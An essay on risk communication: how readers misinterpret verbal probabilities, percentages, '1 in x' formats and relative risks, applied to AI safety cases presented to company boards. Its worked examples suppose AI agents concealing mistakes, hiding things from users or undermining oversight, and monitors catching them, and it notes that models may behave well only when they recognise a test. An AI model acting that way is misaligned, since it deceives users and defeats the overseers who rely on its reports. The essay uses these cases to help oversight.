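Phrases with the same numerical meaning can direct attention to different things. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 participants in total, that compared negative phrases such as "it is unlikely" with positive ones such as "there is a small probability".

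In the first experiment, 301 people in the UK estimated what the phrases meant and completed a sentence about why an area would flood. On average, they took "unlikely" to mean about 19%, "the likelihood is low" about 18%, and "a small probability" and "a small possibility" about 15% each, differences that were not statistically significant. But 91% of the people who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the flood would not happen, such as the area being far from the river, compared with 86% for "the likelihood is low", 43% for "a small probability" and 21% for "a small possibility".

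The choice of phrase can affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier study in which players of a computer game were less willing to evacuate an area when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability".

Readers may also take a negative phrase as a sign of weak evidence. In one of the 2025 experiments, 802 people read a statement from the IPCC about the chance that global warming would reach 3°C, and estimated how many out of 100 scientists would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 when the statement used "unlikely", 59 when it used "a small probability", and 62 when it gave a probability of 10–33%. In another experiment, people who read that a temperature rise in Australia was "unlikely" thought the forecast was based on less evidence than did people who read that there was "a small possibility" of it.

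Juanchich and colleagues suggest that this happens because people often use "unlikely" to contradict somebody. It may also be because readers associate the word with extreme outcomes. When asked to choose an "unlikely" sea-level rise, 60% of participants in the second experiment chose one that none of the climate models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility".

The strength of these effects varied by forecast. For a forecast of lower rainfall in Africa, the difference in perceived agreement was small, and the difference in perceived evidence was not significant. For a high-emissions temperature forecast, neither difference was significant. In the 3°C experiment, there was also no difference in how concerned people were. The participants were members of the British public reading about the climate, and Juanchich and colleagues call for tests on policymakers.

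The researchers did not test "the risk is very low", but it closely resembles "the likelihood is low", which they did test. If it works the same way, a director who reads it will mostly think of reasons why the harm won't happen. That may suit a developer who wants approval, but part of the director's job is to ask how the harm could happen. "There is a small probability that the model will undermine its oversight" would probably prompt that question more often. The results are also a reason to state confidence separately, because readers may otherwise guess the strength of the evidence from a phrase that describes only the size of the risk.

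Negative wording, combined with the drift of readers' estimates towards 50%, can lead them to both overestimate a risk and dismiss it. A reader may think "very unlikely" means 17%, which is far too high for most catastrophic risks, and still treat the event as something that won't happen.

### Why writers don't notice

Kent's board approved reports for months before anyone asked what a phrase meant. Budescu and his colleague Thomas Wallsten later called this an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone else understands a probability phrase as they do. Experiments have since found no relationship between how well people think they have communicated a probability and how well they actually have.

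The illusion is understandable. In the 2009 experiment, each person interpreted a phrase in much the same way from one sentence to the next, so "very likely" seems to any one reader to have a stable and obvious meaning. But interpretations varied widely between people. Budescu and colleagues doubted that the IPCC's authors ever used "very likely" of past temperatures to mean less than 70%, yet a quarter of their participants took it to mean that.

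Like the members of Kent's board, the members of a team that writes a safety case can agree on a phrase but mean different probabilities by it. They may also have used the same phrases together for months, and they won't discover the disagreement by rereading the draft. A better check, which Kent came upon by accident, is for each member to write down a number for every important phrase before seeing anyone else's. If the numbers range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the phrase has been hiding the fact that the team has no shared estimate to report.

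### Scales built from readers' own interpretations

Kent and the IPCC chose numbers for phrases and expected readers to learn them. Ho and colleagues instead based the boundaries of a new scale on the numbers that more than 300 Americans in the 2014 survey had assigned to four phrases presented without a surrounding sentence.

Their simpler method uses only each person's best estimate. The researchers plot how often people chose each number for "very unlikely" and for "unlikely", and put the boundary where the two curves cross. The other method also uses the lowest and highest numbers each person would accept. If someone says "unlikely" runs from 10% to 40%, with a best estimate of 25%, then 25% gets a score of 1 for "unlikely", 17.5% gets 0.5, and 10% gets 0. The researchers average these scores across everyone and assign each number to the phrase with the highest average.

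The second method produced a scale on which "very unlikely" means 0–15%, "unlikely" 15–40%, "likely" 40–75% and "very likely" 75–100%. Ho and colleagues then checked it against the British and Australian responses to the survey. The participants had access to the IPCC's table and had never seen the new scale, yet half of the British estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 27% within the IPCC's. The Australian figures were 45% and 25%.

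Part of the improvement comes from wider ranges, which readers' estimates are more likely to fall within. "Very likely" covers 25 percentage points on the new scale and 10 on the IPCC's. The new scale's range for "likely" also starts at 40%, so a writer can use the word for an event that will probably not happen.

Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with intelligence analysts, building a scale from the ratings of 34 Canadians and testing it on 27 Britons. On average, 79% of the British judgments agreed with the new scale, compared with 53% for the official American scale and 56% for the official British one. The two official scales give different numbers for every phrase, although the two countries share intelligence. The groups were small, but the result suggests that an organisation can improve a scale cheaply by asking its readers what the words mean to them.

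Surveying readers can only record the meanings words already have, so it won't give a safety case a phrase for 1 in 10,000 if readers don't already reserve one for that probability. The Canadian analysts' best-fitting number for "remote chance" averaged 23%, slightly higher than their figure for "very unlikely".

### The case for words

Despite these results, people who report probabilities overwhelmingly prefer words. One reason may be that numbers make it easier to hold a writer to account, as Ho and colleagues point out. A better argument for words is that a number can look more exact than the evidence behind it, and that experts who disagree can sign the same sentence without settling on a figure.

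But a wide range can also express vague evidence, and readers notice its width. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw narrower ranges beside the phrases also gave narrower ranges when asked what the authors could have meant. Budescu and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the range to the evidence, so that one event might be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". The word "likely" alone can't show that difference. A phrase without a range can also exaggerate the experts' disagreement, because readers of "very likely" probably differed more about its meaning than the IPCC's authors did about the climate.

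Later research mostly contradicts the argument that readers also prefer words. Several studies have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. The preference for numbers is weaker when the probability itself is uncertain, as it usually is for misalignment. Kent had earlier given the argument some support by conceding that many readers, like the colleagues who resisted his scale, were "poets" who would ignore the precise meaning of a phrase.

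Writers who object to using numbers can also come to accept them. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that printed numbers beside its phrases from 2004 to 2011, for example "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts objected at first, partly because the numbers might look like scientific measurements. The unit reported that the analysts got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgments as a result.

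It is not clear that a phrase adds anything when numbers are available. In a 2021 study, two researchers introduced 1,236 people in Canada and the United States to NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. Each participant then read a forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in some versions, die. The forecast gave the chance as a phrase, a range, or both. Participants' estimates matched the scale better when they saw the range, with or without the phrase.

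Adding a phrase to a number can make readers' estimates of a risk less accurate. In a 2016 experiment about the risks of a cancer treatment, some people read descriptions such as "common (up to 1 in 10)" and others read only the numbers. Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that read the words overestimated them by far more. This suggests that a word such as "common" can override the number beside it.

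Words remain useful when nobody can defend even a wide range of probabilities. Kent kept "possible" for that situation, and Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to describe the evidence and the level of agreement instead of assigning a likelihood. They forbid using "about as likely as not" to mean that the authors don't know. A developer in this position would do better to say that it cannot estimate the risk, and explain why, than to write "low" or "very low", which readers will take as an estimate.

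### Chances below 1%

None of these experiments shows how readers interpret a phrase that stands for a chance below 1%. The IPCC scale has such a phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", but the lowest phrase in the 2009 and 2014 tests was "very unlikely". The lowest phrase on the American intelligence scale, "almost no chance", means 1–5%, and participants in the study by Wintle and colleagues gave it higher numbers than that. The analysts in the study by Ho and colleagues rated probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, so they could not say that "remote chance" meant 1%, let alone 1 in 10,000.

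European guidance on the side effects of medicines does attach words to much smaller chances. Ho and colleagues mention research which found that people's understanding of those words did not match the guidance, so readers probably misinterpret words for small chances too.

Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some phrases for extreme ranges, such as 0–5% or even 0–1%. They add that this works only if readers recognise that the phrase marks the end of a finely divided scale, and that more than seven phrases may be too many to remember. Even a range of 0–1% would be very broad for a safety case. It would cover both a chance of 1 in 200 and one 50,000 times smaller, the limit of 1 in 10 million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

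## How do readers misjudge numerical probabilities and relative risks?

Replacing "unlikely" with "10%" makes a developer's meaning more precise, but people misread numbers too. They may not know what the 10% is a percentage of, and the same risk can seem larger or smaller depending on how the developer writes it. Comparisons such as "twice as high" can also mislead readers by making a tiny risk sound serious or a serious one sound harmless.

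### A percentage of what?

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a 2002 survey that asked 750 people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. To a meteorologist, it means that rain follows 3 out of 10 days with weather like today's. The survey offered that answer alongside two wrong ones, that it would rain for 30% of the time or in 30% of the region. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the right answer. Only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, where the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

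Most people understood the 30% figure and could restate it as 3 in 10, but they were unsure of its reference class, the set of cases to which a percentage refers. Experience with percentage forecasts helped only slightly. People in Amsterdam had been hearing them since 1975, and most still chose a wrong answer.

The short answer options may have caused some of the errors. When an earlier study in Oregon used longer ones, only 3% of participants chose the time answer and 3% the region answer, although many confused rain at one spot with rain anywhere in the area. The mistake had little effect on people's plans. On average, those who chose the right answer in the 2002 survey would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, and those who chose the region answer would take one at 51%.

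A missing reference class can do more harm in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, meaning that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist discovered the misunderstanding only after switching to "out of every 10 people", which seemed to make patients less anxious.

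Safety cases can have the same problem. Suppose a developer reports a 1% chance that its agent will conceal a mistake. This could mean that the agent conceals 1 in 100 of its mistakes, or that it conceals a mistake in 1 of every 100 tasks. It could also mean that experts see a 1% chance that the agent has any tendency to conceal mistakes. In that case there would probably be no concealed mistakes, but there might be a great many, because every copy of the agent would share the tendency. A board that expects a few incidents at a steady rate would plan routine checks, while one that fears many at once would want a way to shut down every copy.

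Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend adding a sentence that states the reference class and rules out the likely misreadings. Here, the developer could write: "In 1 of every 100 tasks, the agent makes a mistake and conceals it. This does not mean that it conceals only 1% of its mistakes."

### The same risk in different formats

People tend to notice the top number of a fraction more than the bottom one, a habit psychologists call denominator neglect. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports experiments on how to tell people their own risk from the disease. The same risk seemed 11 percentage points larger when written as "x in 100" than as a percentage, 13 points larger as "x in 1,000", and 30 points larger as "1 in x".

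*Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* describes an experiment in which readers saw more danger in the statement that ten of every 100 patients would commit an act of violence than in "a 10% chance" of violence. One explanation is that counts make people picture the victims.

A risk tends to seem higher when it is written as "1 in x" than as an equivalent rate, for example as 1 in 200 instead of 5 in 1,000. Pighin, Savadori and colleagues found this in seven experiments, reported in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*. *1-in-X bias*, which tested 975 adults in five more experiments, concluded that the format makes people overestimate health risks. Later work confirmed the effect but found it smaller than the first experiments suggested.

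The "1 in x" format also makes risks harder to compare, because a larger x means a smaller risk. Suppose one supplier's agent corrupts a file in 1 in 40 tasks and another's does so in 1 in 25. A hurried director might think the first agent is worse. If the rates are written as 25 in 1,000 and 40 in 1,000, the director can see at once that the first agent is safer and that the difference is 15 tasks in every 1,000.

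A developer that can choose a different format for each figure can make some risks look smaller than others without writing anything false. Using one denominator throughout a report prevents this and makes the risks easier to compare.

### Very small probabilities

People often have little sense of how small a risk is. Mammogram screening lowers the chance that a woman in her fifties will die of breast cancer over about 13 years from about 5 in 1,000 to about 4 in 1,000. But *Knowing Your Chances*, by Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, reports that 60% of a random sample of American women believed the benefit was 80 times as large. That would mean saving 80 lives per 1,000 women, when only 5 would have died without screening.

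That survey measured beliefs and did not test how people read printed figures, which are easy to confuse when the risks are small. Most readers see both 0.01% and 0.001% as "tiny", although at a million tasks a year the first means 100 incidents and the second means 10. Giving the expected number of incidents makes the difference obvious.

Giving the expected number of events works less well for rare catastrophes. At a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million, the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, that number is 0.0000001 a year, which is too small to help readers. Comparing the risk with a limit the decision maker has already set is probably more useful. The COVID-19 experiments tested risks only down to 0.01%, and the comparison of formats stopped at 0.1%, where the extra alarm caused by "1 in x" may already have been shrinking, so the same effects may not hold at 1 in 10 million.

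### How many alarms are real?

Suppose an AI agent hides something from its users in 0.1% of its tasks. A monitor examines every task and flags 90% of those in which the agent hides something and 1% of the others. If the monitor flags a task, how likely is it that the agent hid something?

It is tempting to answer 90%. But 90% is the share of harmful tasks that set off an alarm, and the question asks for the share of alarms that come from harmful tasks. These are both conditional probabilities, meaning that each applies only within a certain group, and they can be very different. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for getting from one to the other, gives:

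(0.1% × 90%) ÷ (0.1% × 90% + 99.9% × 1%) ≈ 8%

The calculation is easier in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases within a single larger group:

- Out of 10,000 tasks, the agent hides something in 10.
- The monitor flags 9 of those 10.
- It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless tasks.
- So 9 of its 109 alarms are real, or about 8%.

The counts must all come from the same 10,000 tasks. "90 of every 100 harmful tasks and 1 of every 100 harmless ones" also uses counts, but it leaves out how rare the harmful tasks are, so it helps the reader no more than percentages would.

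A director who confused the two shares would think that about 98 of the 109 alarms were real, and might stop a useful deployment. The monitor caught nine of the ten harmful tasks and reduced the number that people had to check from 10,000 to 109, but another director might decide it was worthless after learning that 100 of the alarms were false.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, which would become 10 out of 110. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of harmless tasks would raise that share to 9 out of 19. The share also depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. If the agent hid something in 10% of its tasks, the same monitor would raise 990 alarms, and 900 of them would be real. A developer therefore cannot predict what share of alarms will be real without some idea of how often the agent misbehaves, which may be what it hopes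 to learn from the monitor.

Even a highly accurate test can produce as many false alarms as real ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an HIV test that detects 99.9% of infections and correctly clears 99.99% of uninfected people. Among 10,000 men at low risk, about one has the virus and tests positive, and about one without it also tests positive. A man in this group who tests positive therefore has only a 50% chance of being infected.

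### How much do natural frequencies help?

Natural frequencies help considerably, but most people still get Bayesian reasoning problems wrong. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 4% of people solved such problems when given probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that one reason for the failures was that many people turned the frequencies back into probabilities before trying to calculate.

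Some groups, such as medical students, do better. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, natural frequencies raised the students' share of correct answers from 7% to 45%. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, the share rose from 6% to 42% when the frequencies were given in text, and to 60% when they were shown in a tree diagram instead.

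Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015), in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, tested people more like the readers of a safety case. They gave 181 executives and 259 management students business problems, such as working out how likely it was that a defective part came from a particular supplier. Using natural frequencies instead of percentages raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 39%. Most of the gain came from the students, who went from 15% to 41%. The executives went from 27% to 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the most senior group, which included many directors and vice-presidents, 23% were right with percentages and 30% with natural frequencies.

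Hoffrage and colleagues speculate that executives relied more on intuition and less on arithmetic. Knowing some statistics may not help much. Of the 91 students they asked, 69% had heard of Bayes' rule, but those students did no better than the others.

People's wrong answers to these business problems were mostly too low, whereas wrong answers to medical problems are usually too high, perhaps because a medical test typically looks for something rare and detects most cases of it. A good monitor for misalignment would do the same, so directors will probably overestimate how many of its alarms are real.

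Readers are also poor judges of which format helps them. *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* found that almost nobody could work out what a test result meant from percentages, while almost 30% could from natural frequencies. Yet people rated the information about equally useful in both formats. A developer that asks its directors which version they find more useful may therefore learn little about which one they understand.

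In a safety case, the developer can do this calculation for readers and state the result, such as "Of the monitor's 109 alarms, 9 were real." The natural frequencies can follow for anyone who wants to check it.

### The pill scare of 1995

On October 18, 1995, the British government wrote to 190,000 doctors and pharmacists about seven brands of contraceptive pill, and it warned the public the next day. According to three new studies, these "third-generation" pills carried about twice the risk of blood clots in the veins as older pills.

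By October 13, the government's medicines agency already had the absolute numbers. It estimated about 15 clots a year per 100,000 women on older pills and about 30 on the newer ones, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament. In a debate a week after that answer, also in Hansard (1996), the MP Jeremy Bray gave a figure of 5 for women not taking the pill. EMEA's *Combined oral contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2001), a review by the European medicines regulator, gives 60 for pregnancy.

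| Group | Blood clots per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Women not taking the pill, per year | 5 |
| Women on older pills, per year | 15 |
| Women on third-generation pills, per year | 30 |
| Pregnancies | 60 |

"Twice the risk" therefore meant about 15 extra clots per 100,000 women a year, or roughly 1 in 7,000. But many women stopped taking the pill. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the following year, and about as many extra births. *Health information and health outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011) found that after the warning, conceptions rose by about 7% and abortions by about 9% over five months. Most of the effect was among women under 25 of lower socioeconomic status. Women who stopped taking the pill and became pregnant roughly doubled the clot risk they were trying to avoid.

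The warning was about right. EMEA reviewed the studies behind it and the later ones, and still put the risk of clots from the newer pills at 1.5 to 2 times that of the older ones, or 10 to 20 extra clots per 100,000 women a year. This contradicts Del Bono and colleagues, who write that later evidence disproved the original studies.

Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that absolute numbers would have prevented the 1995 pill scare. This is plausible but cannot be tested, and officials did try to put the risk in context. The health secretary told Parliament that the main message had been that the risk was about half that of pregnancy and that women should keep taking their pills until they had seen a doctor (Hansard, 1995). In *Anatomy of a Pill scare*, Calman (1995), the government's chief medical officer, called the risks "small" but did not say how small.

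The way the warning was issued may have frightened people as much as the ratio did. The press release advised most women on the newer pills to change brands, and some doctors learned of the problem from the news. A woman who couldn't reach her doctor had received an urgent national warning, with only the word "small" to judge the risk by.

Absolute numbers can also make a risk look too small. About 1.5 million British women were taking the newer pills. If all of them did so for a full year, 15 extra clots per 100,000 women would mean 225 extra clots. Bray's estimate was lower, at 75 to 150 extra clots and one or two extra deaths each year. One woman might reasonably ignore an extra risk of 1 in 7,000, but a regulator responsible for all 1.5 million could not. A safety case should therefore give both the chance of harm per use and the total harm expected at the planned scale.

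### Why relative risks are persuasive

A relative risk is one risk divided by another. If a drug reduces the chance of a hip fracture over three years from 10% to 5%, it halves the risk, a relative reduction of 50%. The absolute reduction is five percentage points. A drug that reduced the chance from 0.01% to 0.005% would also halve it.

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* summarises a 2011 review by Akl and colleagues of 35 studies with 83 comparisons between formats. People understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well. But the same benefit seemed larger in relative terms, by 0.41 standard deviations, and was more persuasive, by 0.66. (A difference of 0.5 would put the average person in one group ahead of about 69% of the other.)

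Good understanding therefore doesn't protect people from being swayed. A director may be able to explain exactly what "a 50% reduction" means and still be more impressed by it than by "from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000". The review has important limits for safety cases because none of its studies involved policymakers or measured what people actually did. Akl and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate quality.

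Mixing relative and absolute risks is especially misleading. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a leaflet which stated that hormone replacement therapy protected women against colorectal cancer "by up to more than 50 percent", while the risk of breast cancer might rise by "0.6 percent (six in 1,000)". The leaflet gave the benefit as a relative change and the harm as an absolute one. In absolute terms, the therapy prevented fewer than six cancers per 1,000 women, so it caused more cancers than it prevented, but 60 of 80 women who read the leaflet concluded the opposite.

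An AI developer could make the same mistake by reporting that a new model "cuts coding errors by 40%" but "raises the rate of unauthorised actions by 0.1 percentage points". If the developer instead reported that coding errors fell from 10 to 6 per 1,000 tasks and unauthorised actions rose from 1 to 2, a director could see that the model prevented four errors for each extra unauthorised action. The director would still need to know how serious the errors and unauthorised actions were to judge whether the trade was a good one.

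### "Higher than for previous models" and "reduced by 90%"

Anthropic's April 2026 risk rating for Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models", did not show readers how large the risk was or how much it had increased.

Invented figures show how little comparisons of this kind reveal. Suppose the harm is an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and each figure is the chance of that event per year.

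| Statement | Could mean | Could also mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Higher than for previous models" | From 1 to 2 in 100 million | From 1 to 2 in 100 |
| "Reduced by 90%" | From 10 to 1 in 100 million | From 10 to 1 in 100 |
| "Adds 5% to the existing risk" | From 20 to 21 in 100 million | From 20 to 21 in 100 |

The limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is 1 in 10 million, or 10 in 100 million. In every row, the risk from the system itself is below that limit in the middle column and at least 100,000 times the limit in the right-hand column. Someone who sees only the statement can't tell which column applies.

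A claim of "reduced by 90%" should also specify what was reduced. A developer might mean that its safeguards stopped 90% of the attacks in a test, which is not the same as removing 90% of the risk. If the safeguards stop clumsy attacks and miss skilled ones, the remaining 10% could include nearly all the attacks that would have killed anyone. A better statement would be: "In our test, 100 of 1,000 attacks succeeded without the safeguards and 10 succeeded with them. Our most skilled testers carried out all 10." The board can then see which attacks to worry about.

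### When marginal risk is useful

A good argument for reporting marginal risk, the risk that a system adds, is that a decision about the system can change only that risk. If an attacker could get the same help from another company's model, refusing to release this one would deny people its benefits while preventing little harm. The British government reasoned similarly when it compared the risks of the pill with those of pregnancy, since a woman who gave up contraception might well become pregnant.

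But the answer depends on the baseline. By the figures above, a third-generation pill caused 25 more clots per 100,000 women a year than no pill and 15 more than an older pill, but about 30 fewer than the same number of pregnancies. All three comparisons are correct. The comparison with pregnancy mattered to a woman who might otherwise use no contraception, but not to one who could switch to an older pill. An AI developer can likewise compare a model with its own previous model, with a competitor's best model or with a world that has no such systems, and it has an incentive to choose the comparison that makes its model look safest.

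Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose ten companies each add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully tell its board that it adds little to the risk the other nine already create. Together they create a risk of about 1 in 100 a year, which no board approved.

The argument also seems weaker for misalignment than for misuse. An attacker who already has one capable model may gain little from a second. But a misaligned agent with access to a company's systems can damage them whether or not competitors have similar agents, so most of its risk is additional.

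*What Is My Cancer Risk?*, a study of online risk calculators, recommends giving people absolute and comparative figures together, because the comparison helps them judge how important the risk is. For marginal risk, this means naming the baseline and giving the absolute risk with and without the new system. A developer might write: "We estimate that models already available create a 20 in 10,000 chance of such an event each year. Releasing ours would raise this to 21 in 10,000."

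The developer should state its confidence in the difference as well as in the two totals. If the true figure could easily be 5 or 80 instead of the estimated 20, an increase of 1 may be little more than a guess, unless the developer has separate evidence about what its own model adds. A board that sees both totals may decide that 20 in 10,000 is already too high and not want to add to the risk.

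## Do experts and officials misread risk less than the public?

The evidence suggests that directors and regulators read risk estimates only slightly better than the public does, if at all, even though they tend to be well educated and many have spent years making decisions about risk. Physicians make much the same mistakes about medical tests as students do, and delegates at the Paris climate conference gave a scientific forecast less weight than business students did. Short courses can prevent many calculation errors, but a reader who calculates correctly may still discount an unwelcome answer.

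### Physicians and test results

Gigerenzer (2011) asked 160 gynaecologists how likely it was that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. He told them that 1% of women have the disease, and that the test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy women. The answer is about 9%, by the same calculation as for the monitor's alarms. But 60% of the gynaecologists put it at 80–90% and 19% put it at 1%, so what a patient was told about her result might have depended on which doctor she saw.

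*How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) reports how several groups did on problems like this one, given in percentages and in natural frequencies. The table shows the share of correct answers for these groups and for the executives who worked on business problems in the 2015 study of managers.

| Group | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
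| Students in various fields | 16% | 46% |
| Medical students | 18% | 57% |
| Physicians | 10% | 46% |
| Law students and jurists | 3% | 45% |
| Executives | 27% | 36% |

Only the medical students and the physicians worked on the same problems, so comparisons with the other rows are rough. The 48 physicians had practised for an average of 14 years, yet they did somewhat worse than the students. Experience with a particular test didn't seem to help either. One clinic director with 32 years of experience got the wrong answer on a problem stated in percentages, about a test he had performed himself. He then got the right answer on a problem stated in natural frequencies, about a test whose results he had never had to explain to anyone.

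Physicians aged 40 or under got 35% of their answers right, compared with 21% for older physicians. This was probably not because more of the younger physicians had learned Bayes' rule, since medical students who had heard of the rule got 49% right, compared with 47% for those who hadn't.

People whose job is to explain a risk can also get it wrong. A researcher visited 20 German public health centres as a client and asked the AIDS counsellors what a positive HIV test would mean for a man at low risk. Fifteen counsellors said it was 99.9% or 100% certain that he was infected, although the true chance was about 50%. Lawyers' mistakes could be just as serious. Law students and jurists were more likely to convict when they read DNA evidence expressed as probabilities.

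### Knowing which statistics matter

A reader can do the arithmetic correctly and still rely on the wrong figure. Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?*, surveyed 412 American primary care physicians about two hypothetical screening tests. One raised the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis from 68% to 99%. The other cut deaths from cancer from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people. Only the second result shows that screening saves lives, but 69% of the physicians said they would "definitely recommend" the first test, compared with 23% for the second.

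Five-year survival can rise without anybody living longer. If doctors diagnose a group of patients with cancer at 67 and they all die at 70, the five-year survival rate is 0%. If screening finds the same cancers at 60 and the patients still die at 70, the rate is 100%. Screening also finds cancers that would never have caused harm, and the patients who have them count as survivors.

The physicians may partly have been responding to the size of the numbers, since a rise from 68% to 99% looks far more impressive than a fall from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000. But their answers to general questions suggest that they also misunderstood what counts as evidence. When asked what proves that screening saves lives, 76% accepted better survival rates, almost as many as the 81% who accepted lower death rates in a randomised trial, and 47% accepted the detection of more cancers.

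A safety case could mislead a board in the same way. In an invented example, a monitor flags 100 incidents a month, of which 40 cause damage, so 60% end harmlessly. The developer installs a more sensitive monitor, which flags the same 100 incidents and 300 harmless ones. Now 90% of flagged incidents end harmlessly, but the agent does as much damage as before. A director with a background in finance could check the percentages and still not notice that the damage hasn't fallen.

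### Intelligence analysts and their own scales

Intelligence analysts use probability phrases in their work, and their employers give them official definitions. Even so, when Ho and colleagues compared how 27 British analysts interpreted these phrases with the British defence intelligence scale, the two matched mainly at the ends of the scale. The analysts' interpretations fell within the official range 96% of the time for "almost certain" and 72% for "highly unlikely", but only 42% for "unlikely" and 24% for "probable".

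Part of this disagreement arises because the official range for "unlikely" was only 15–20% and the analysts rated probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, so 20% was almost the only answer that could count as correct. A better measure of whether the analysts shared a vocabulary is how far they differed from one another. For "unlikely", the standard deviation of their readings, a measure of spread, was 22 percentage points among the British analysts, 28 among the 34 Canadians and 21 among the members of the public whom Wintle and colleagues tested. For "likely", it was 10 among the British, 19 among the Canadians and 13 among the public. The analysts had no clear advantage, although the questions differed between the studies and many of the public could see the official definitions.

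Training people to use fixed definitions may not solve this. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn to associate certain phrases with certain numbers. Their interpretations still vary as much as other people's when the context changes.

Experts do seem to have an advantage when they use numbers. Wintle and colleagues also cite evidence that forecasters of political and military events can accurately distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, whereas people asked to list probability phrases tend to produce only five or six. If this is also true of the specialists who write safety cases, a board that receives their estimates in words gets less information than the specialists have.

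### Negotiators at the Paris conference

The best evidence about senior officials comes from the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers there in person for *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (2017). More than half of the policymakers were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations.

The policymakers first estimated how likely the world was to warm by less than 2°C, by 2–3°C, by 3–4°C or by more than 4°C by 2100. The researchers then described a specific path for future emissions, showed the policymakers what 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked for new estimates based on those predictions. Someone with no special knowledge of the models should have repeated the forecast. Only 19% came close to doing so, and 18% did not change their estimates at all. Most moved towards the forecast, but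 on average their new estimates were still closer to their original ones than to the forecast.

The researchers also ran the experiment with European MBA students who were preparing to play national delegates in a simulated negotiation. The students started with similar beliefs to the Paris group but moved further towards the forecast, and 25% repeated it almost exactly. Within the Paris group, negotiators stayed further from the forecast than other policymakers did.

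Bosetti and colleagues suggest several explanations. The policymakers were more confident in their original estimates than the students were. Negotiators may have been reluctant to give a number that conflicted with their country's position. The policymakers may instead have answered a different question, judging whether the emissions path was realistic rather than taking it as given. Some may also have reasonably doubted that the spread of 30 models captured all the uncertainty. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't prove that the policymakers were biased, but it does show that a decision maker can receive a clear numerical forecast and largely keep their original view.

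The format made some difference. Some policymakers saw only the average forecast and the range that contained 90% of the models' predictions. Others also saw a dot for each model outside that range, or a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw every model generally moved closer to the forecast, except in their estimates for warming above 4°C. The format had no significant effect on the students.

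Basic errors were common among both the policymakers and the students. The four temperature ranges covered every possibility, so each person's probabilities should have added up to 100%. Only 18% of the policymakers' original estimates did, and the students were no better.

### Numeracy, subject knowledge and motive

Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, helps somewhat. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, more numerate people kept closer to the official meanings of probability phrases. The correlation was 0.25, which is large enough to matter but leaves most of the differences between readers unexplained. Education level made no significant difference, although it did in the IPCC experiments. In the study of NATO's scale, numerate people also kept closer to the official meanings, as did people who were more open to evidence against their own views.

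Low numeracy is partly a problem of how numbers are presented. Six of the physicians Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe said they could not deal with numbers, and one claimed to be "too stupid" for mathematics. When given natural frequencies, these six reasoned correctly as often as their colleagues.

Numeracy can't replace knowledge of the subject. *Cancer screening risk literacy of physicians in training* found that numeracy helped trainee doctors understand evidence and resist bias, but they also needed to know what each screening statistic could prove. Only half of them could work out from a ten-year trial whether a test saved lives. Those who already favoured screening tended to understand the evidence less well.

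Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, points out that decision makers often know a great deal about strategy and policy but lack the specialist knowledge to interpret an analysis. A director may likewise understand the company's market and legal duties without knowing that a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested.

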